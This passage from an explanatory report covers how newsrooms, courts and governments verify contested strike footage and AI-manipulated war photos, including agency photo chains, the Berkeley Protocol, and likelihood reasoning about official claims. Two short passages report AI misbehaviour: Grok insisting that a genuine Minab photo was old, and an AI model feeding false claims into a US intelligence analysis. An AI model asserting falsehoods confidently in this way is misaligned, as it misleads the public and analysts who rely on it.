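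Ukraine's experience also supports giving specific warnings. Its government had warned of a deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering, and when one appeared in March 2022, Zelensky quickly exposed it. In dozens of the tweets that Twomey and colleagues studied, people treated it as something they had expected. The fake was badly made, so the warning may have contributed little to its failure.

The best answer to the objection is probably to tell people which clips are real as well as which are fake. PolitiFact did this in its guide to the Iran war, which warned readers about false accusations of AI use and gave the photograph of the Tehran crowd as an example. Nobody seems to have tested whether such advice makes people better at judging strike footage or only more cautious about all footage.

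## What counts as verified for newsrooms, courts and foreign governments

Most people rely on a newspaper, a court or their own government to verify a strike clip. But "verified" can mean anything from "the president's account posted this" to "the strike happened as described", so the word helps only if readers know what somebody checked and how. If reporters matched the roofline to a satellite image, for example, they checked where the clip was filmed, but not when, whether it was edited or what the target was.

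How sure somebody needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost:

*odds needed = cost of acting on a false claim ÷ cost of ignoring a true one*

An editor who thinks printing a falsehood is nine times as bad as missing a true story needs odds of 9 to 1, or 90% confidence, to print a claim as fact. A judge who thinks a wrongful conviction is 50 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal needs 98%, and a government that thinks retaliating over a false claim is 200 times as bad as failing to retaliate over a true one needs 99.5%. These ratios are invented. An editor who isn't confident enough can still report the claim and say who made it, but a judge has to decide whether to convict.

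### The note on the first boat video

Donald Trump posted the first boat-strike video on 2 September 2025, and by the next day Reuters (2025) had sent it to client newsrooms in a silent 43-second package. In a note at the end of the script, Reuters said it had made "initial checks", which included running the video through a manipulation detection tool that "did not show evidence of manipulation". It called thorough verification "an ongoing process".

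The note is honest, but it deals only with integrity and doesn't name the tool or give its error rates. The credit line settles the origin by naming Trump's Truth Social account. The shot list dates the pictures to 2 September, apparently on Trump's word alone. Nothing in the package warns that the recording might continue after the clip ends. Reuters also sent the script once without the note and had to refile it, so some clients may have used the video without any warning.

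A still from the video later illustrated Raw Story's *Insiders make bombshell claim video of Trump's deadly drug boat strike*, an article about what the clip had left out. The Reuters caption attributes the claims about the drugs and the destination to Trump, but it presents as fact that the US military struck the vessel in the southern Caribbean. A few lines later comes the same note that verification was unfinished. A careful caption would have attributed the location too.

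Reuters was more careful with footage it hadn't seen. Its *Video shows final, confused moments of survivors of U.S. boat strike* (2025) attributes its description of the longer recording to two sources familiar with it. They said the first munition burst in the air above the crew, and that two men then clung to a severed piece of the bow. The attribution lets readers see that Reuters is vouching for what its sources told it, not for the recording.

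Reuters could have done little more with the boat clip. Reuters (2026), an explainer on the agency's methods, describes a team that sorts through hundreds of pictures and videos a day and may publish a dozen. The team tries to find and interview the person who filmed, reads any metadata, and compares the scene with weather reports, satellite and street-level images, and other witnesses' videos. It also runs several AI detectors, which it calls "not foolproof". Most of these steps are impossible for a clip of a boat on open water that was shot by a military crew and stripped of its metadata.

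### What AFP and AP require

Agence France-Presse (AFP) has a stricter written rule about detectors. According to AFP's *How we work*, its fact-checkers can't rely on a detection tool's result alone and must always make other checks, such as a reverse image search. The reason, according to AFP's *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026), is that even tools experts have built to examine pictures sometimes make errors. Under AFP's rule, the tool result in the Reuters note would not be enough to call the boat video genuine.

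In *Standards around generative AI*, Barrett tells Associated Press journalists not to use material if they have "any doubt at all" that it is authentic. Applied literally, this rule could exclude most strike footage, since there is nearly always some doubt about a clip that nobody outside the military can examine. But a president's decision to publish a video is news even if the video is fake. Barrett makes an exception for AI-generated illustrations and artworks that are themselves the subject of a story, provided the caption labels them clearly. A disputed strike clip doesn't fit that exception neatly, because journalists don't know whether it would be accurate to label it AI-generated.

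AP's older rules on press releases are more useful here. AP's *Telling the Story* forbids journalists to publish a release in its original form. They must judge its credibility, add information from other sources, write their own story and attribute anything that somebody could reasonably dispute. Daniszewski, writing for AP, applies the same principle to tweets, which now carry many strike claims. A newsroom that followed these rules could show Southern Command's clip, but it couldn't present the command's caption as its own reporting.

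### Synthetic pictures that reached the news in 2026

Newsrooms with careful rules still published synthetic pictures during the Iran war. In early March, Dutch media reported that ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, had removed about 1,000 Iran photographs from its database because it suspected some were AI-manipulated. Two days later, the broadcaster RTL said it had used three of them. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* later admitted that it had also used a manipulated image.

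DW's fact-check traced the pictures to SalamPix, an Iranian agency. SalamPix supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to several other agencies' databases, where newsrooms got them. One picture seems to show smoke over a Tehran street after a missile strike, but the writing on a wall and a car is gibberish, and the windows bulge. DW found similar flaws in older SalamPix pictures, including one supposedly from a protest in November 2022, so the agency had probably been supplying fakes for years.

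*Der Spiegel* had a forensics company examine five suspicious pictures. The Decoder's *Iranian propaganda images made with AI end up in major German media* lists nine other affected outlets, including *Die Zeit*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and DW. A reader who saw the same picture in several of these outlets might have thought that several newsrooms had confirmed it, when they had all got it from one supplier.

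An editor could have spotted the flaws in the Tehran picture by zooming in, so the main problem was that nobody looked closely. DW receives an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day, or one every 0.6 seconds. German law's "agency privilege" generally allows a newsroom to rely on material from recognised agencies. Kaptur, a site about the photography business, describes a chain in which each company vouches for the one before it and is also supposed to check the picture.

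Suppose each of three companies catches 70% of fakes. If they check independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of fakes reach readers. If the second and third companies trust the first instead of checking, 30% reach readers.

The corrections were fairly good. RTL published an explanation of which pictures it had removed and why. DW removed every SalamPix picture, including any that may have been genuine, and added a note under each article it changed. Many agencies blocked SalamPix or sent "kill notices", which tell clients to withdraw a picture. But these notices don't reach people who saved the picture or saw it on social media.

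When newsrooms correct a fake picture, they also need to tell readers whether the event itself happened. News outlets published the AI-enhanced picture of an American pilot in Kuwait, Al-Monitor reports, and the pilot really had come down there. A note saying only "we have removed an AI image" could have led readers to think the whole incident was invented.

Newsrooms also have to defend real pictures. After the school strike in Minab, social media users accused the Spanish broadcaster RTVE and other outlets of publishing a fake picture of the destruction. X's chatbot Grok kept saying for hours that the picture was old, according to EBU. RTVE could answer because its journalists had checked the picture and could explain how. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* advises every newsroom to explain its checks, and cites as an example a *New York Times* column on how the paper assessed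 a photograph Trump posted that supposedly showed the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs on an American warship.

### How to report a clip when only its origin is known

Here is a report on an invented strike for which a newsroom has established only who posted the video:

> The US military released a ten-second video on Monday and said it showed a strike on drug traffickers in the Caribbean that killed six people. The video shows a boat and then an explosion. We confirmed that the clip came from the military's official account. We could not establish where or when the military filmed it, who was on board or what the boat was carrying. The military has not released the rest of the recording.

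The first sentence attributes the whole claim, including the location and the number of deaths. The second describes only what a viewer can see. "Boat" is safer than "drug boat" or "fishing boat", and "explosion" is safer than "missile strike". The last sentence should appear only if the newsroom has asked for the full recording or knows that one exists.

The headline needs the same care because, as Daniszewski points out, some people read nothing else. "US says it killed six in boat strike" is accurate, but "Video shows US strike on drug boat" is not, even if the article has no errors.

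### What investigators should save for a court

A court may examine a clip years after everyone else has forgotten it, by which time the original post may be gone. The main guide to preparing for this is OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office wrote with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. It describes a cycle of six phases, which investigators repeat as new information turns up. For a strike clip on a ministry's account, they would go roughly like this:

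1. **Inquiry.** The investigator searches systematically and records the search terms, the assumptions and the route to each useful item.
2. **Preliminary assessment.** The investigator judges whether the clip is relevant, apparently reliable and safe to download. If it is likely to disappear, the investigator saves the best available copy at once and looks for a better one later.
3. **Collection.** The minimum for a court is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the full page. The investigator should also save the video file, its metadata and any relevant comments, and record who collected it, on what machine and at what time. A hash then fixes the file's exact contents.
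4. **Preservation.** One copy stays untouched as evidence, and analysts work on others. A log, called the chain of custody, records everyone who has held the evidence and what they did with it.
5. **Verification.** Investigators examine the source, the file and the content separately, then check that the results fit together.
6. **Analysis.** They interpret the clip, draw conclusions and list the gaps that the next round should fill.

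The protocol also includes IT experts' advice to keep at least three copies, on two types of storage, with one in a different place. These precautions are useful even for a ten-second video, because militaries can take strike videos down, as the coalition against ISIS did.

These steps protect a file only from the moment of collection. Archivists call a file authentic if it hasn't changed since then, and OHCHR notes that lawyers use the word differently. An investigator who hashed NATO's Grdelica video in April 1999 would have preserved it at the wrong speed, and the same procedure would also preserve a fake.

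The verification phase deals with what happened earlier, and some of its advice suits strike footage. Investigators should write "first copy found online" rather than "first copy online", because somebody may have shared the file privately before. They should look into a source's funding and affiliations. They should also remember that precise claims are easier to prove or disprove, which is a good reason to press a ministry for coordinates. An incomplete clip can still be evidence, but the gaps affect how much weight it deserves.

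### What courts and inquiries ask of contested video

Mehandru and Koenig write that journalists developed many open-source investigation methods, but that courts demand more verification and a documented chain of custody. The International Criminal Court's technical protocol for digital evidence requires each item to come with metadata that includes the chain of custody in chronological order, the identity of the source, and the original author and recipient, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*.

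An outsider can supply only part of this record for official strike footage. It would start with the download from the ministry's page and omit everything between the drone's camera and the press office. Testimony from someone in the military could fill the gap, as could a file signed from the camera onward. Otherwise, the court would have to rely on wreckage, witnesses and satellite images that match the clip. A missing author doesn't necessarily rule out an item, since OHCHR says there are other ways to authenticate it.

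Good records also make it easier to rebut a false claim that footage is AI-generated. If an investigator hashed a clip an hour after a strike, a defendant can't plausibly argue that someone made it the following month, though they can still argue that someone made it within that hour.

An inquiry can avoid depending on any single video by combining many kinds of evidence, as the UN mission on Iran did for the Minab school strike. The mission's standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. The same evidence could therefore justify the mission's findings but be too weak to convict a particular officer.

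The American lawsuits over boat-strike footage turn on access, so better authentication methods wouldn't help the plaintiffs.

### What a foreign government may know

A government can use everything that journalists use, and some governments have much more:

| Evidence | What it can help settle | What publishing it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Its own spy satellites | Damage, and which aircraft or ships were nearby | How sharp the pictures are and when the satellite passes |
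| Intercepted messages | Who gave the order and what they thought the target was | Which phones or radios it can listen to |
| Radar tracks | What flew or sailed where, and when | The radar's range and blind spots |
| Raw video from an ally | What happened before and after the public clip | The ally's sensors and tactics |
| Debris | The weapon and sometimes its maker | Little, except that its experts have been to the site |

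Radar could answer a question that boat-strike videos leave open. Its range over the sea is limited mainly by the curve of the Earth:

*range in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)*, with both heights in metres

A radar on a hill 100 metres high could detect a boat that rises one metre above the water from up to about 45 kilometres away (4.12 × (√100 + √1)). International waters begin about 22 kilometres out, so the radar could show whether the boat was in them. An aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle detect the boat from almost 400 kilometres away. A small fibreglass boat reflects radar poorly, so the true ranges would be shorter.

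Stored tracks could also help check other claims about a strike. After the attack of 2 September 2025, Guardian Media, a Trinidadian news group, relayed a claim that two other boats carrying drugs had taken the same route earlier that night without being stopped. A neighbouring country with good coastal radar might know whether three boats went that way, but the radar would not show what they carried.

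Secret evidence can also mislead the people who have it, as the coalition's drone footage of Basim Razzo's property in Mosul did. AI has added another source of error. *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026) relays a report about an American analysis written by a person who relied on false claims from an AI model. The title's claim about war is dramatic and second-hand, but the failure is plausible because secrecy also keeps out people who might notice the mistake.

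### How much a government's word is worth

A government often announces only its conclusion. How much the announcement should change anyone's belief depends on what the government would have said if the conclusion were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country at war announces a success 95% of the time when there was one and 60% of the time when there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, so a claim that was 50% likely to be true before the announcement is only 61% likely after it. A well-informed government with no stake in the war might confirm 30% of true claims and only 2% of false ones. Its confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 15 and would raise the same claim from 50% to 94%.

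The bystander's silence is much weaker evidence. The bystander would stay silent on 70% of true claims and 98% of false ones, so its silence lowers the probability that a claim is true only from 50% to 42%.

The *Washington Examiner* reported that the United States had confirmed that Pakistan shot down Indian Rafales in May 2025. The United States wasn't fighting on either side, so its confirmation deserves more weight than Pakistan's own statement, but it doesn't verify every number or location that Pakistan announced.

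### Publishing the evidence or protecting the source

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosing evidence can do permanent harm just to win one argument. If an army learns that a foreign government can hear a particular radio channel, it will stop using that channel, and that government may miss the warning of the next attack. An informant could be killed. Allies may stop sharing video if a partner publishes it. And the people the evidence is meant to persuade can still dismiss it as AI-generated.

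The best argument for disclosure is that outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss. In Minab, for example, American intelligence had listed the school as a military target, although older satellite images available to journalists showed a wall between it and the naval base. Publishing the evidence also lets people judge a claim without trusting the government that makes it.

Which argument is stronger depends on the type of evidence. An intercept is hard to publish without revealing how somebody obtained it, so the argument for secrecy is usually stronger. A picture of a damaged building is easier to release, because a government can blur it or, unless the imaging company is withholding images of the area, buy a commercial image that shows the same thing. The government can also publish only the coordinates and the time, so others can look for themselves.

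Private viewing by a trusted third party is a compromise, but after the boat-strike briefings the viewers gave incompatible accounts, and the public couldn't tell who was right. It would work better if the viewers had to agree on a short written list of facts before they left and record any disagreement. The list could include how long the men were visible and whether they tried to turn the boat over.

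### What a state without spy satellites can do

A smaller state can start by asking the attacker for the original video file and its hash, the full recording, and the time and coordinates of the strike. Specific requests like these are harder to deflect than a demand for "proof".

The state can also commission satellite images of a strike on land. For a strike at sea, coastal radar logs, distress calls and interviews in fishing towns are usually more useful.

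Physical evidence may be the most valuable kind, and a state can examine it without a space programme. When the boat from the strike of 6 November 2025 washed up in Colombia, the authorities there had better access to the evidence than most intelligence agencies would. They could test the packets that came ashore, trace the engine's serial number and identify the dead, though they were slow to start the autopsies.

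If the attacker has a recording and the victims' government has the wreckage, that government can propose a joint inquiry in which experts accepted by both sides examine the evidence together. To be credible, the inquiry would need to fix its questions in advance, log who handled each item and let dissenting members publish their views. An attacker with an accurate account might still refuse in order to protect its sensors. If the proposal let it blur the video and share only the minutes around the strike, it would have less reason to refuse, and a refusal would be stronger evidence that the recording contradicts its claim.
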